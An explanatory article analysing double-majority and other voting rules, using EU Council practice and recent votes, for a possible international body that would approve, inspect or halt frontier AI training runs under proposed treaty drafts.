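# Double-majority voting in an international body for frontier AI: what a test of states plus population prevents and permits

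## What is a double majority, and what would an AI oversight body vote on?

A double majority is a voting rule that requires a proposal to pass two separate tests. Between countries, these are usually a states test, which requires support from a set share of the member states, each counting once, and a population test, which requires those states to contain a set share of the members' total population. The best-known example is in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member governments vote on EU laws. Since 2014, most of its decisions have needed support from at least 55% of the states, containing at least 65% of the population, and it takes at least four states to block one.

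Some researchers and campaigners want an international body that could approve or forbid the largest AI training runs, and several have drafted treaties to set one up. Any such body needs a voting rule, and a few large actors could dominate it. Counting people as well as states seems to address this problem. Judging how well it would work requires distinguishing three powers: passing a decision alone, blocking one, and carrying on regardless of what the body decides. A voting rule distributes the first two powers but does not directly affect the third.

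### Ways of counting votes

Under one state, one vote, each member has a single vote of equal weight. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes according to population, money paid in or some other measure. At the World Bank, a member's votes depend mostly on its shares in the bank's capital. A supermajority is any threshold above a bare majority, commonly two-thirds. Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects, often without a vote. A veto lets a single member block a decision, and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has one over the Council's substantive resolutions.

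Organisations mix these rules, and their practice can differ greatly from the written rules. Members of the World Trade Organization may adopt its budget by a two-thirds majority that includes more than half of the whole membership, but they have adopted it by consensus instead. The unused rule may still matter, because a member that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle beforehand.

Double majorities existed before the EU adopted one. A change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A change to the Australian constitution needs a majority of voters nationally and majorities in at least four of the six states. Both countries count individual ballots. Canada's general formula for amending its constitution is closer to what an international body would use. The federal parliament and two-thirds of the provincial legislatures must agree, and those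 provinces must hold at least half of the national population. Each legislature's assent counts for everyone in its province, including those who disagree. A population test between governments works the same way, so if the government of 100 million people votes yes, all 100 million count as yes.

### A small example

Suppose five states, A to E, have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the population. A proposal passes if at least three states support it and those states together hold more than half of the population.

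The two largest states, A and B, have 70% of the people between them but cannot pass anything alone, because they are only two states. The three smallest, C, D and E, meet the states test but cannot pass anything alone either, because they have only 30% of the people. Either group can therefore block a proposal by withholding its support, so the body decides nothing when the two groups disagree.

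The attraction of the rule is that any group that passes a proposal must include at least one of the two large states and at least one of the three small ones. Its drawback becomes clear when we count every possible group. Five states can form 32 groups, including the empty group and the group of all five, and a group can block a proposal if and only if the states outside it could not pass it on their own.

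| Rule | Groups that can pass a proposal | Groups that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| At least three states | 16 | 16 |
| More than half the population | 15 | 17 |
| Both tests | 13 | 19 |
| Either test | 18 | 14 |

(The population test alone gives 15 and 17, not 16 and 16, because A and D hold exactly half of the people and B, C and E hold the other half. Neither group has more than half, so neither can pass a proposal and both can block.)

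Joining two tests with "and" therefore makes passing harder and blocking easier, because supporters have to satisfy both tests while opponents can block a proposal by defeating either one. A few populous states can defeat the population test, and a larger number of small states can defeat the states test. Joining the tests with "or" does the reverse, and would let A and B pass proposals that every other state opposed.

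Who can block a proposal depends on the thresholds as well as the structure. In the example, A cannot block alone because the other four states have 60% of the people. It needs B, C or D to join it; E is too small to help. If the population threshold were raised to 65%, the EU's figure, A could block alone without growing, because the other four states would fall short. The EU guards against this by requiring at least four states to form a blocking minority.

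### What the body would vote on

Developers train a large AI model by running software that processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a new model at or near the most capable level. The usual measure of its size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

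As a rule of thumb, that total for most language models is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 4,700 years to do this. Finishing in a hundred days would take around 17,000 such chips running together, plus the buildings to house them and the electricity to run them.

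Regulators would use computing to pick out the training runs that matter mainly because they can assess it before training starts. They would like to know how dangerous the finished model will be, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. The developer can estimate the computing beforehand, and inspectors can check the estimate against chips and power supply. A run large enough to matter is also hard to hide. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already used a computing threshold. It presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP posed "systemic risk" and placed extra duties on the developer, though it did not require a licence to train.

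Computing is only a proxy for danger, so someone has to keep revising the threshold. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which means a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold may count little or none of that.

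*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by the research group Forethought, lists scope and membership among the main choices in designing such an organisation. For a body that oversees AI training, scope is essentially the set of questions put to a vote, and four are likely to come up.

The body might vote on whether to approve a particular training run. A company or its government would apply in advance, stating the planned computing power, the site and the safety measures, and the members would approve or reject that application. Where training requires permission, a group of members able to block approval can prevent the model from being built.

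The body might instead vote to change a threshold, which is a general rule rather than a decision about a named applicant. Lowering the threshold brings more companies and countries under control, and raising it releases some of them. If a blocking group stops the change, the old threshold stays and becomes more permissive as methods improve, even though nobody voted to loosen it.

Members would also vote on whether to send experts to inspect a data centre, perhaps because a state seems to have understated what it is running there. They would need to decide quickly, since a training run may be over in a few months. The suspected state may itself have a vote, and blocking the inspection would protect it from scrutiny.

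Lastly, the members might vote to stop a training run already under way, for example after an accident or a worrying test result. If they fail to agree, the run continues.

If a company in state A of the five-state example wants to train a model and needs the body's approval, C, D and E can together refuse it, even if A and B both want the run. If the run has already started and the other states want to halt it, A can block them with the support of any one of B, C or D. The voting rule and the populations are the same in both cases, but A is much better protected in the second because the default, meaning what happens to the run if the body reaches no decision, is different.

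### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body can approve or forbid a training run today. The newest intergovernmental organisation for AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated and will host. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). The organisation was still being set up at that time.

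Its charter does contain a voting rule. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. A Council of all the members makes decisions, and it can act only if two-thirds of them attend. Article 7 makes consensus the normal method. If the members cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. The rule therefore requires a supermajority of states but has no population test, so China's vote counts as much as Laos's.

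Because not all members have to attend, a two-thirds majority can be slightly less than half of the membership. With 29 members, 20 must attend, and if all 20 vote, 14 can carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 are needed.) With 38 members, 26 must attend and 18 can carry a decision. Abstentions could reduce the number of votes needed further, since only members who vote are counted. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and with three members, two could hold a valid meeting. If one of those two abstained, the other could decide alone.

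The functions that Magliveras lists are cooperative and civilian, and none of them covers training runs: matching supply with demand among the members, building skills and capacity, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. He speculates that the organisation might one day produce binding rules, but he expects that the EU, which has its own AI law, will never want to join. Applying a binding rule to a particular data centre would also require some further power.

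The United Nations' work on AI is advisory. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI despite strong objections from the United States (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A second UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in July. Magliveras judges that these initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty that would create it.

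The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is in use, but it does not set up an authority that licenses training.

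The most recent government proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain puts this agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

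Burnham warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is close to the concern behind proposals to license training runs. Of the votes described above, the third guardrail most closely resembles the one on an inspection. But the announcement names no body that could order the checks or refuse a run, and it includes no voting rule. The G20 has no charter and works by consensus, so a compact agreed there would need the agreement of every government whose companies it was meant to restrain.

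## How does the EU's double majority work, and what does its four-state minimum change?

The Council of the EU adopts about 80% of EU legislation by double majority, according to its guide *Qualified majority*. The current rule, in Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union, is called the Lisbon rule after the treaty signed in Lisbon in 2007. It requires yes votes from at least 55% of member states, which means 15 of the 27, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. It also takes at least four members to block a proposal. If fewer than four withhold their support, the proposal passes even if its supporters represent less than 65% of the population.

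### Reading the rule

It is easy to take the four-state minimum for a third hurdle. In fact it gives proposals a way around the population test. If only three states withhold their support, the other 24 can pass the proposal however few people they contain. The whole rule is therefore:

A proposal passes if at least 15 states support it and those states hold at least 65% of the population. It also passes if at least 24 states support it, whatever their share of the population.

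Varela and Prado-Dominguez (2012), in *Negotiating the Lisbon Treaty*, write it this way, and so do Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*. (Petróczy and Csató also print a second version, in which supporters must always meet the population test, and call it equivalent. It is not. Any 24 states already satisfy the 15-state requirement, so in that version the four-state minimum would do nothing. The slip does not affect their results, because they leave the clause out of their calculations.)

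The Council of the European Union updates the population figures every year. Its *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the figures for 2026, which put the EU's population at 452.2 million. Germany has 18.47% of it, France 15.18%, Italy 13.19%, Spain 10.86% and Poland 8.29%. Every other member has less than 5%, and Malta has 0.13%.

| States withholding support | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
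|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Denmark | 24 | 65.03% | Passes both tests |
| Germany, France, Italy | 24 | 53.2% | Passes because of the four-state minimum |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 23 | 53.0% | Blocked on population |
| The 13 smallest states | 14 | 90.4% | Blocked on states |
| All except the five largest | 5 | 66.0% | Blocked on states |

A proposal can thus pass even if three governments representing 47% of the EU's people object. If Malta, with 574,000 people, also objects, the proposal fails. Large states can still block proposals under the four-state minimum, but they need a partner, which can be of any size.

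The five largest states have just enough people to pass the population test by themselves, since the other 22 have only 34% of the population. If the five backed a proposal that all the others opposed, only the states test would stop it. The states test also lets the 13 smallest members block a proposal, though together they have less than 10% of the population. The four-state minimum doesn't affect such a block, because 13 states are far more than four.

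The four-state minimum can therefore only help a proposal pass. It stops groups of fewer than four large states from blocking a proposal, but gives no state a new way to block one. A small state that fears the large ones benefits from it only when it wants a proposal to pass.

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because supporters have to reach fixed shares of the whole membership. Malta could therefore complete the block in the table by abstaining. In the World AI Cooperation Organization, by contrast, an abstention makes a decision easier to adopt. The EU also treats abstentions differently on matters that require unanimity, where a minister who abstains does not prevent adoption under Article 238 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016).

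The 55% figure applies when the proposal comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or the EU's foreign policy chief. The Commission drafts nearly all EU laws and has no vote in the Council, so the states voting on a law usually did not write it. For proposals from elsewhere, Article 238 raises the states test to 72%, or 20 of the 27 members, and leaves the population test at 65%. Any eight states can then block a proposal, including the eight smallest, which have 3.2% of the population. Article 238 is worded as an exception to Article 16(4) and does not repeat the four-state minimum. On a literal reading, Germany, France and Italy could block such a proposal without a fourth state.

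A fixed minimum of four also causes trouble when some members do not take part in a vote, because it does not adjust to the smaller membership as percentages do. Dehousse, Coussens and colleagues (2004) pointed this out in *The Results of the Intergovernmental Conference*, soon after governments agreed on the minimum. Article 238 therefore uses a formula when only some members vote on a Commission proposal. A block must contain at least one more state than the smallest number of participating states that could together hold more than 35% of the participating population. Among the 21 states that use the euro, Germany and France together have 42% of the people, so the smallest number is two and a block needs three states. For the EU as a whole the formula gives four, because no two members together exceed 35% but several groups of three do.

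According to EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority*, opponents who fall short of a block can still seek a postponement if they reach 55% of what either kind of block requires, and the Council then looks for a solution. For a block based on population, that threshold is a little over 19% of the EU's population, which Germany could reach with one partner the size of Croatia.

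### Where the four-state minimum came from

Before the Lisbon rule, each government had a negotiated number of votes. The Treaty of Nice, which EU leaders agreed in December 2000, gave Germany 29 votes and Spain and Poland 27 each, although those two countries each had only about half of Germany's population. A decision needed nearly three-quarters of the votes and the support of at least half of the states. Any government could also ask for a check that the states in favour represented at least 62% of the EU's population.

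In July 2003 a convention drafting an EU constitution proposed a simpler rule, under which a decision needed the support of half of the states, with 60% of the population. Dehousse and colleagues thought this more transparent than the Nice system and better at producing decisions, but noted that it would substantially strengthen the most populous states. Spain and Poland, which stood to lose the most, refused to accept the rule at a summit in December 2003, as the Los Angeles Times' *EU Constitution Talks Collapse* reported, and the negotiations broke down.

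Spain changed government the following spring, and the new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, accepted the principle of a double majority. In return, according to Agence Europe, he wanted a test of half the states plus one, a population threshold of two-thirds, and a requirement that at least four states form a blocking minority. That requirement would have prevented three states from blocking a decision, however large their combined population. Poland also wanted a four-state clause, but its version would have made blocking easier. It wanted any four states with 12% or 15% of the population to be able to block a decision, RFE/RL reported.

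Both governments also wanted a higher population threshold, arguing that making decisions easier to block would limit the power of the largest members. A group of 13 small and medium-sized states replied that a higher threshold would make it hard to reach decisions and give the large countries more power.

The arithmetic supported the 13. On the 2006 populations of the 27 states that were members from 2007, a 60% threshold would have let three trios of states block: Germany with any two of France, Britain and Italy. A 65% threshold would have raised the number to ten, adding France, Britain and Italy together, and Germany with one of those three and either Spain or Poland. The higher threshold helped Spain and Poland to block, but it helped the four largest states more.

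The four-state minimum prevented all ten of these trios from blocking on their own. It seems to have been added late. At the end of May 2004, Spinant (2004) reported in the newspaper *European Voice* that negotiators were close to a deal on 55% and 65% and were unlikely to attach further conditions, but the text that leaders approved on 18 June contained several. The Centre for European Reform (2004), a think tank, described the four-state minimum as a safeguard that Poland and Spain had obtained as compensation for the votes they were giving up. *Council Voting in the Constitutional Treaty* (Baldwin and Widgrén, 2004) called it a constraint on the blocking power of the biggest members, then Germany, France, Britain and Italy. All ten trios contained at least two of those four. Six also contained Spain or Poland, so the minimum limited those two countries' own power to block as well.

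French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, but in June 2007 EU leaders agreed to keep its voting rule in what became the Treaty of Lisbon. They delayed its start until November 2014, and until the end of March 2017 a government could still ask for a vote under the Nice rules.

### Counting the possible votes

Twenty-seven states can divide into supporters and everyone else in 2²⁷ ways, or about 134 million. Researchers who study voting power count how many of these divisions pass a proposal and how often each state's vote changes the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2007), in *Analysis of QM Rule Adopted by the Council of the European Union*, did this for the Lisbon rule within weeks of the 2007 summit. They found that the four-state minimum ruled out ten blocking groups, the trios described above. They called its effect on voting power "negligible" and left it out of the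 rest of their analysis.

The number has since doubled, mainly because of Brexit. Britain belonged to five of the ten trios, and those disappeared when it left. But its departure also raised every remaining state's share of the total. In 2006 Germany and France had 29.5% of the population between them, and they now have 33.65%, so they need only a small third partner to pass 35%. On the 2026 figures, the clause cancels 20 blocks:

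- Germany and France with any one of 13 other states, from Italy down to Bulgaria
- Germany and Italy with Spain, Poland, Romania or the Netherlands
- Germany with Spain and Poland
- France and Italy with Spain or Poland

Small population changes can alter the number of blocks that the four-state minimum cancels. Petróczy and Csató count 21 on 2022 data and 22 on 2023 data. Denmark misses the list by about 133,000 people.

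Twenty out of 134 million is still a tiny share, and Felsenthal and Machover's word is fair for what they measured, an average over every possible division. But some divisions are much likelier than others, and most will never occur. Negotiators might face one in which Germany, France and Italy oppose a law that the rest of the EU supports, and in that case the clause reverses the result.

Petróczy and Csató calculate that 13.2% of all possible groups of states can pass a proposal. They also recalculate this share for population thresholds from 51% to 80% and thresholds of 11 to 20 states, which shows how sensitive it is to the rules.

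| Population required | States required | Groups that can pass a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% |
| 65% (present rule) | 15 | 13.2% |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% |
| 60% | 17 | 8.4% |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% |

The row with 60% and 17 states comes from a Franco-German working group, which recommended in September 2023 that both thresholds be 60%. Although this would lower the population threshold by five points, it would raise the states threshold from 15 to 17, and the share of groups that can pass a proposal would drop by more than a third. According to Petróczy and Csató, the working group had not examined this effect. They find that any population threshold above 68%, or any states threshold above 16, makes passing a proposal harder than it is now, whatever the other threshold is.

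The Shapley–Shubik index measures each state's voting power, which can be compared with its share of the population to see who gains and loses. If states declare their support one at a time, in random order, a state's index is the probability that its declaration gives the proposal enough support to pass. On the population figures in force in 2023, Germany had 18.59% of the people and 17.87% of the voting power, Poland had 8.41% and 6.84%, and Malta had 0.12% and 0.83%. The states test thus shifts some power from the large members to the very small ones, but Germany still has more than twenty times as much as Malta.

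Lower thresholds need not change this balance much. If a decision requires 14 states and 61% of the population, Spain loses the most power, about 2%. With 13 states and 57%, Germany loses the most, about 3%. But every rule they considered that makes decisions easier reduces the power of either most states or the states where most people live, and changing the EU treaties requires every government's agreement. They also warn against combining a high population threshold with a low state threshold, which can give large members more power than their populations justify.

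A country's voting power depends on the EU's membership as well as the thresholds, so it can change without any amendment to the rule. Several studies that Petróczy and Csató review found that Brexit mainly benefited the large countries. Another estimated that if Turkey, Ukraine and Montenegro joined, the five largest current members would lose almost 20% of their voting power, mostly because of Turkey's size.

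### Why the counts can mislead

A proposal would have a 13.2% chance of passing only if every government decided its vote by tossing a coin. Baldwin and Widgrén used this kind of calculation to warn in 2004 that the Nice rules would cripple the EU. They put the chance of passage for a random proposal at 2.1% with 27 members, compared with 7.8% when the EU had 15 and 12.9% under the rule that later became the Lisbon rule. The Council nevertheless kept adopting laws under the Nice rules for ten years.

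Part of the explanation is that officials bargain over a text and revise it before ministers vote, and by then approval is usually a foregone conclusion. Felsenthal and Machover anticipated this, and suggest reading the percentages as a measure of how long and difficult the bargaining will be. Even that may overstate what the percentages show, because opponents who assemble a blocking minority usually want a better offer from the other governments and seldom want to kill the proposal. Once enough of them have had a better offer, the block dissolves. On this view, the thresholds affect what a law contains much more than whether it passes. That seems right for the EU, where the same governments meet every week, most of them want most proposals to succeed in some form, and a delay of a year is usually bearable.

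Coin-tossing also exaggerates the importance of the states test. If each of the 27 governments tossed a coin, fewer than 15 would vote yes about 65% of the time, and the states test would defeat the proposal. For the states test alone to stop a proposal, at least 13 states have to withhold support while holding no more than 35% of the population, so the opposition must consist mostly of small countries. Real governments almost never divide this way. They tend to divide over farming, trade or who pays into the budget, and those disputes put large and small countries on both sides. In ordinary business, the double majority is therefore close to a single majority of population.

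A test that never defeats a proposal may still have deterred some from being made. The five largest states could meet the population test on their own, but because they need the votes of ten more states, they have no reason to draft laws for their own benefit. It is hard to know how often this has mattered, because nobody records proposals that were never made.

Bargaining also helps to explain why governments settled on a stricter rule than the one in the Convention's 2003 draft. Varela and Prado-Dominguez measured each state's chance of swinging a yes-or-no vote and found that every member had less influence under the Lisbon rule than under the draft, which makes the 27 governments' unanimous preference for it seem odd. They then simulated decisions in which a proposal can fall anywhere along a scale of 27 positions, members take turns to propose, and each wants the result to be close to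 its own position. In that simulation every member did better under the Lisbon rule, though Poland barely gained. This is probably because a proposer who needs more support has to make a more moderate offer, which lowers everyone's risk of an outcome they strongly dislike. Felsenthal and Machover's blunter explanation is that governments care much more about being able to block proposals than about being able to pass them.

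### Three large states and the AI Act

In late 2023 the four-state minimum could have decided a dispute about AI. The Commission's original draft of the AI Act had no provisions for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products such as ChatGPT. According to Euronews (2024), the European Parliament added a long list of obligations for them. The Council, which had to agree the final text with the Parliament, was negotiating over those obligations that autumn.

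On 9 November several governments turned against any such rules at a Council working group meeting. Germany, France and Italy led the reversal, under pressure from AI companies at home, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended that day's talks two hours early. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper that called for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Three days later Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) concluded that the Council would foreseeably lack a qualified majority for regulating these models.

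Formally, the treaty did not let Germany, France and Italy block the rules on their own. They had 47.07% of the EU's population on the figures then in force, so the other 24 states, with 52.93%, would have failed the population test. But a blocking minority must include at least four states, so the rules would have passed if all 24 had voted for them. Germany, France and Italy needed a fourth state, of any size, to vote against or abstain.

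The published accounts do not identify a fourth government. Tech Policy Press mentions the three "in particular", which leaves room for others, and Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* describes France as firm and other countries as somewhat more flexible. The three do so much business with the other 24 governments that they could probably have found a fourth without much difficulty. Spain, which was chairing the Council, did not test their threat. It thanked them for their contribution and said it would keep working towards an agreement. The four-state minimum therefore did not deprive the three of their bargaining power, but at most made their threat depend on a partner they had not yet named.

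The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal in December, after more than 37 hours of negotiation. The final Act keeps binding duties for general-purpose models but lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. France and Germany continued to seek lighter requirements for the most powerful models into the new year, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

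Their resistance ended after Germany changed its position. Germany agreed to the text in the last week of January, followed by Italy, and then by France on 2 February 2024, the day all 27 states endorsed it, according to Startupbusiness' *EU countries all agree on the text of the AI Act*. Without Germany, France and Italy had about 28% of the EU's population between them. To block the text, they needed at least two more states with a combined share of nearly 7%, so adding Malta alone would no longer have been enough. A coalition of large states that needs only one more small state to block a text can collapse when one large member leaves.

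### The Mercosur vote of January 2026

The four-state minimum did not affect the outcome when the Council voted on the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, a bloc made up of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. Enough states opposed the agreement to meet the minimum, but their combined population was too small to block it.

Negotiations over the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur had lasted 25 years, and many European farmers feared the competition. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hoped to sign the agreement in December 2025 but could not, because it lacked a qualified majority. Italy's late opposition had made it the swing vote, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). Belga News Agency's *EU member states approve Mersocur free trade agreement* reports that von der Leyen then offered changes to the EU's farm budget and agricultural rules to win Italy over.

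EU ambassadors voted on the EU-Mercosur agreement on 9 January 2026. Twenty-one states supported it, France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against it, and Belgium abstained. RTÉ's *Writing was on the wall prior to EU-Mercosur vote* calls this a comfortable majority. The majority was comfortable by number of states, with six more than the rule requires, but it was closer by population.

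| | States | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Voted against | 5 | 28.8% |
| Voted against or abstained | 6 | 31.4% |
| The same six with Italy | 7 | 44.6% |
| Needed to block on population | at least 4 | more than 35% |
| Needed to block on states | 13 | any |

The six fell short by about 16 million people. Italy, with nearly 60 million, would have closed the gap, but so would Romania (19 million), the Netherlands (18 million), or a pair such as Greece and Bulgaria. Italy therefore mattered partly because of its size and partly because it was the government whose vote was still in doubt. Il Sole 24 Ore credits Italy's yes vote with securing the majority.

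Belgium's abstention added 2.6 points to the opposition, the same as a no vote would have. Without it, adding either Romania or the Netherlands alone would not have completed the blocking minority.

France had by far the largest population of the opposing states and faced the most pressure at home, with farmers demonstrating in Paris on the eve of the vote. But France and its allies could not stop the agreement. Italy, which has a smaller population than France, had blocked it in December and obtained concessions for farmers before allowing it to pass three weeks later.

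## Who would vote, and who could veto, under the treaties drafted to limit AI training?

Two treaty drafts from 2025 set the same limits on AI training but have very different voting rules, neither of which takes population into account. In one, a council of 15 countries decides by majority and no country has a veto. In the other, the council starts with only the United States and China, and either can block nearly any decision.

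Both drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group. MIRI wants governments to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) until somebody knows how to build it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and its website carries the 15-country version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed an agreement that shares most of its wording with the book's treaty but has different voting rules.

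Each draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller ones do not. Both drafts describe these numbers as guesses.

The limits are low. The 500-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 60 times the ban's limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

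Neither treaty provides an ordinary licence for training a frontier model. A company could train one legally only if the body granted an exemption or raised the limit, so anyone able to block those decisions could keep the ban in place.

### Fifteen seats and no veto

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Each member country has one vote in its Conference, which sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The Conference also elects ten of the 15 members of an Executive Council, spread across the world's regions, for two-year terms. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A director-general runs the Technical Secretariat, which does the daily work.

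The membership is the same as the Security Council's, but no member has a veto. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a majority. Appointing or removing the director-general takes a two-thirds majority. An exemption from the training limits also takes two-thirds, and the director-general must judge the activity safe. Exemptions might cover safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and they can allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's supervision.

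An exemption needs two-thirds of the 15 members, or ten votes, so the ten elected members could grant one even if all five permanent members opposed it. Blocking an exemption takes six votes. An ordinary decision needs a majority, which is eight votes when everyone votes, and blocking one also takes eight. The United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models, would therefore need four partners to block an exemption and six to block an ordinary decision. The EU's four-state minimum similarly prevents two large states from blocking a decision alone.

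None of these rules depends on population. India, the most populous country, would have to win an election to get a seat, while Britain and France would always have one. Each country voting in that election would have an equal vote, whatever its population.

Under the two-thirds requirement, an exemption for one kind of activity needs ten votes, but raising the limit for everyone needs only a majority. The Secretariat proposes the change, and the Council tries to reach consensus. If it has not done so within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six votes can be enough, or fewer if some members abstain. Governments that could not find ten votes for an exemption might therefore find enough to raise the limit instead. The main obstacle would be the director-general, who has to propose the change and whom the Council can remove only by a two-thirds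 vote. A very large increase might also count as a "fundamental" revision, which requires an amendment to the treaty.

The director-general can change the limits alone if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so in this case blocking approval can loosen the rules. Suppose a new method made runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous. The director-general could lower the limit immediately, but if half of the Council members voting rejected the change, the old limit would return after 30 days.

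Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty sets out the procedure for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The country hosting the run must report it in advance, with the training code and an estimate of the compute it will use, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. However, the agency can give notice that it needs more time as often as it likes, and a country that finds the delay excessive can appeal only to the director-general or the Council. The 30-day clause therefore keeps the agency from holding up a run through neglect, but does little to stop it from deliberately delaying a run it dislikes.

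The agency can order a pause in one of these runs after it has started, without a Council vote, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the agency considers the run safe. The article does not specify which part of the agency gives the order.

Sending inspectors to a suspected site takes a majority of the whole Council, which is eight of 15 votes. A suspected country with a seat can still vote, but its one vote is unlikely to protect it. It is better protected by its right to approve the individual inspectors, a right shared by the country that requested the inspection. The agency keeps lists of acceptable inspectors so that approval does not cause delay, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours.

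Changing the voting rules would be much harder than winning a vote under them. An amendment fails if a single party rejects it, so the smallest member can block one as easily as the United States can. An amendment recommended by the Council takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. An agency founded on this draft could adopt a double majority later only if no member objected.

The treaty's most drastic measure needs no prior vote. A member with credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage or attack the facilities involved, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The Council can also recommend such action or call for sanctions. A note to Article XI of *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the Council's recommendations might go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as can happen under the Chemical Weapons Convention.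 The five permanent members would regain their vetoes at the Security Council.

### Two seats, each with a veto

Scher and colleagues start with a council of two members, the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, so either member can block a proposal. Each can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which replaces the Secretariat. There is no conference of all the parties. Other countries can sign the agreement and send staff to help run the controls on research. The council may invite some of these countries to take part in its debates, but they have no vote.

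A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start until inspectors representing the American and Chinese governments are on site and have approved it in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list. This applies in every member country, so a Brazilian university with 16 H100s that wanted to train a model for more than a week would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If one of them did nothing, the run could not begin. Under the book's treaty, a run of the same size can go ahead by default.

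Exemptions would be easier to obtain than under the book's treaty. The technical body can authorise one, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the exemption stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. The director-general has to consider the activity safe, but the two governments appoint and can remove the director-general. If both wanted an exemption that suited their own companies, no other country could vote it down.

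The veto is most awkward when the United States or China is itself under suspicion. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where somebody suspects a violation, requires consensus in the council, so either country could block an inspection of a data centre on its own territory. The veto over the technical body has no stated exceptions either, so on a literal reading each country could also cancel an order to pause one of its own training runs.

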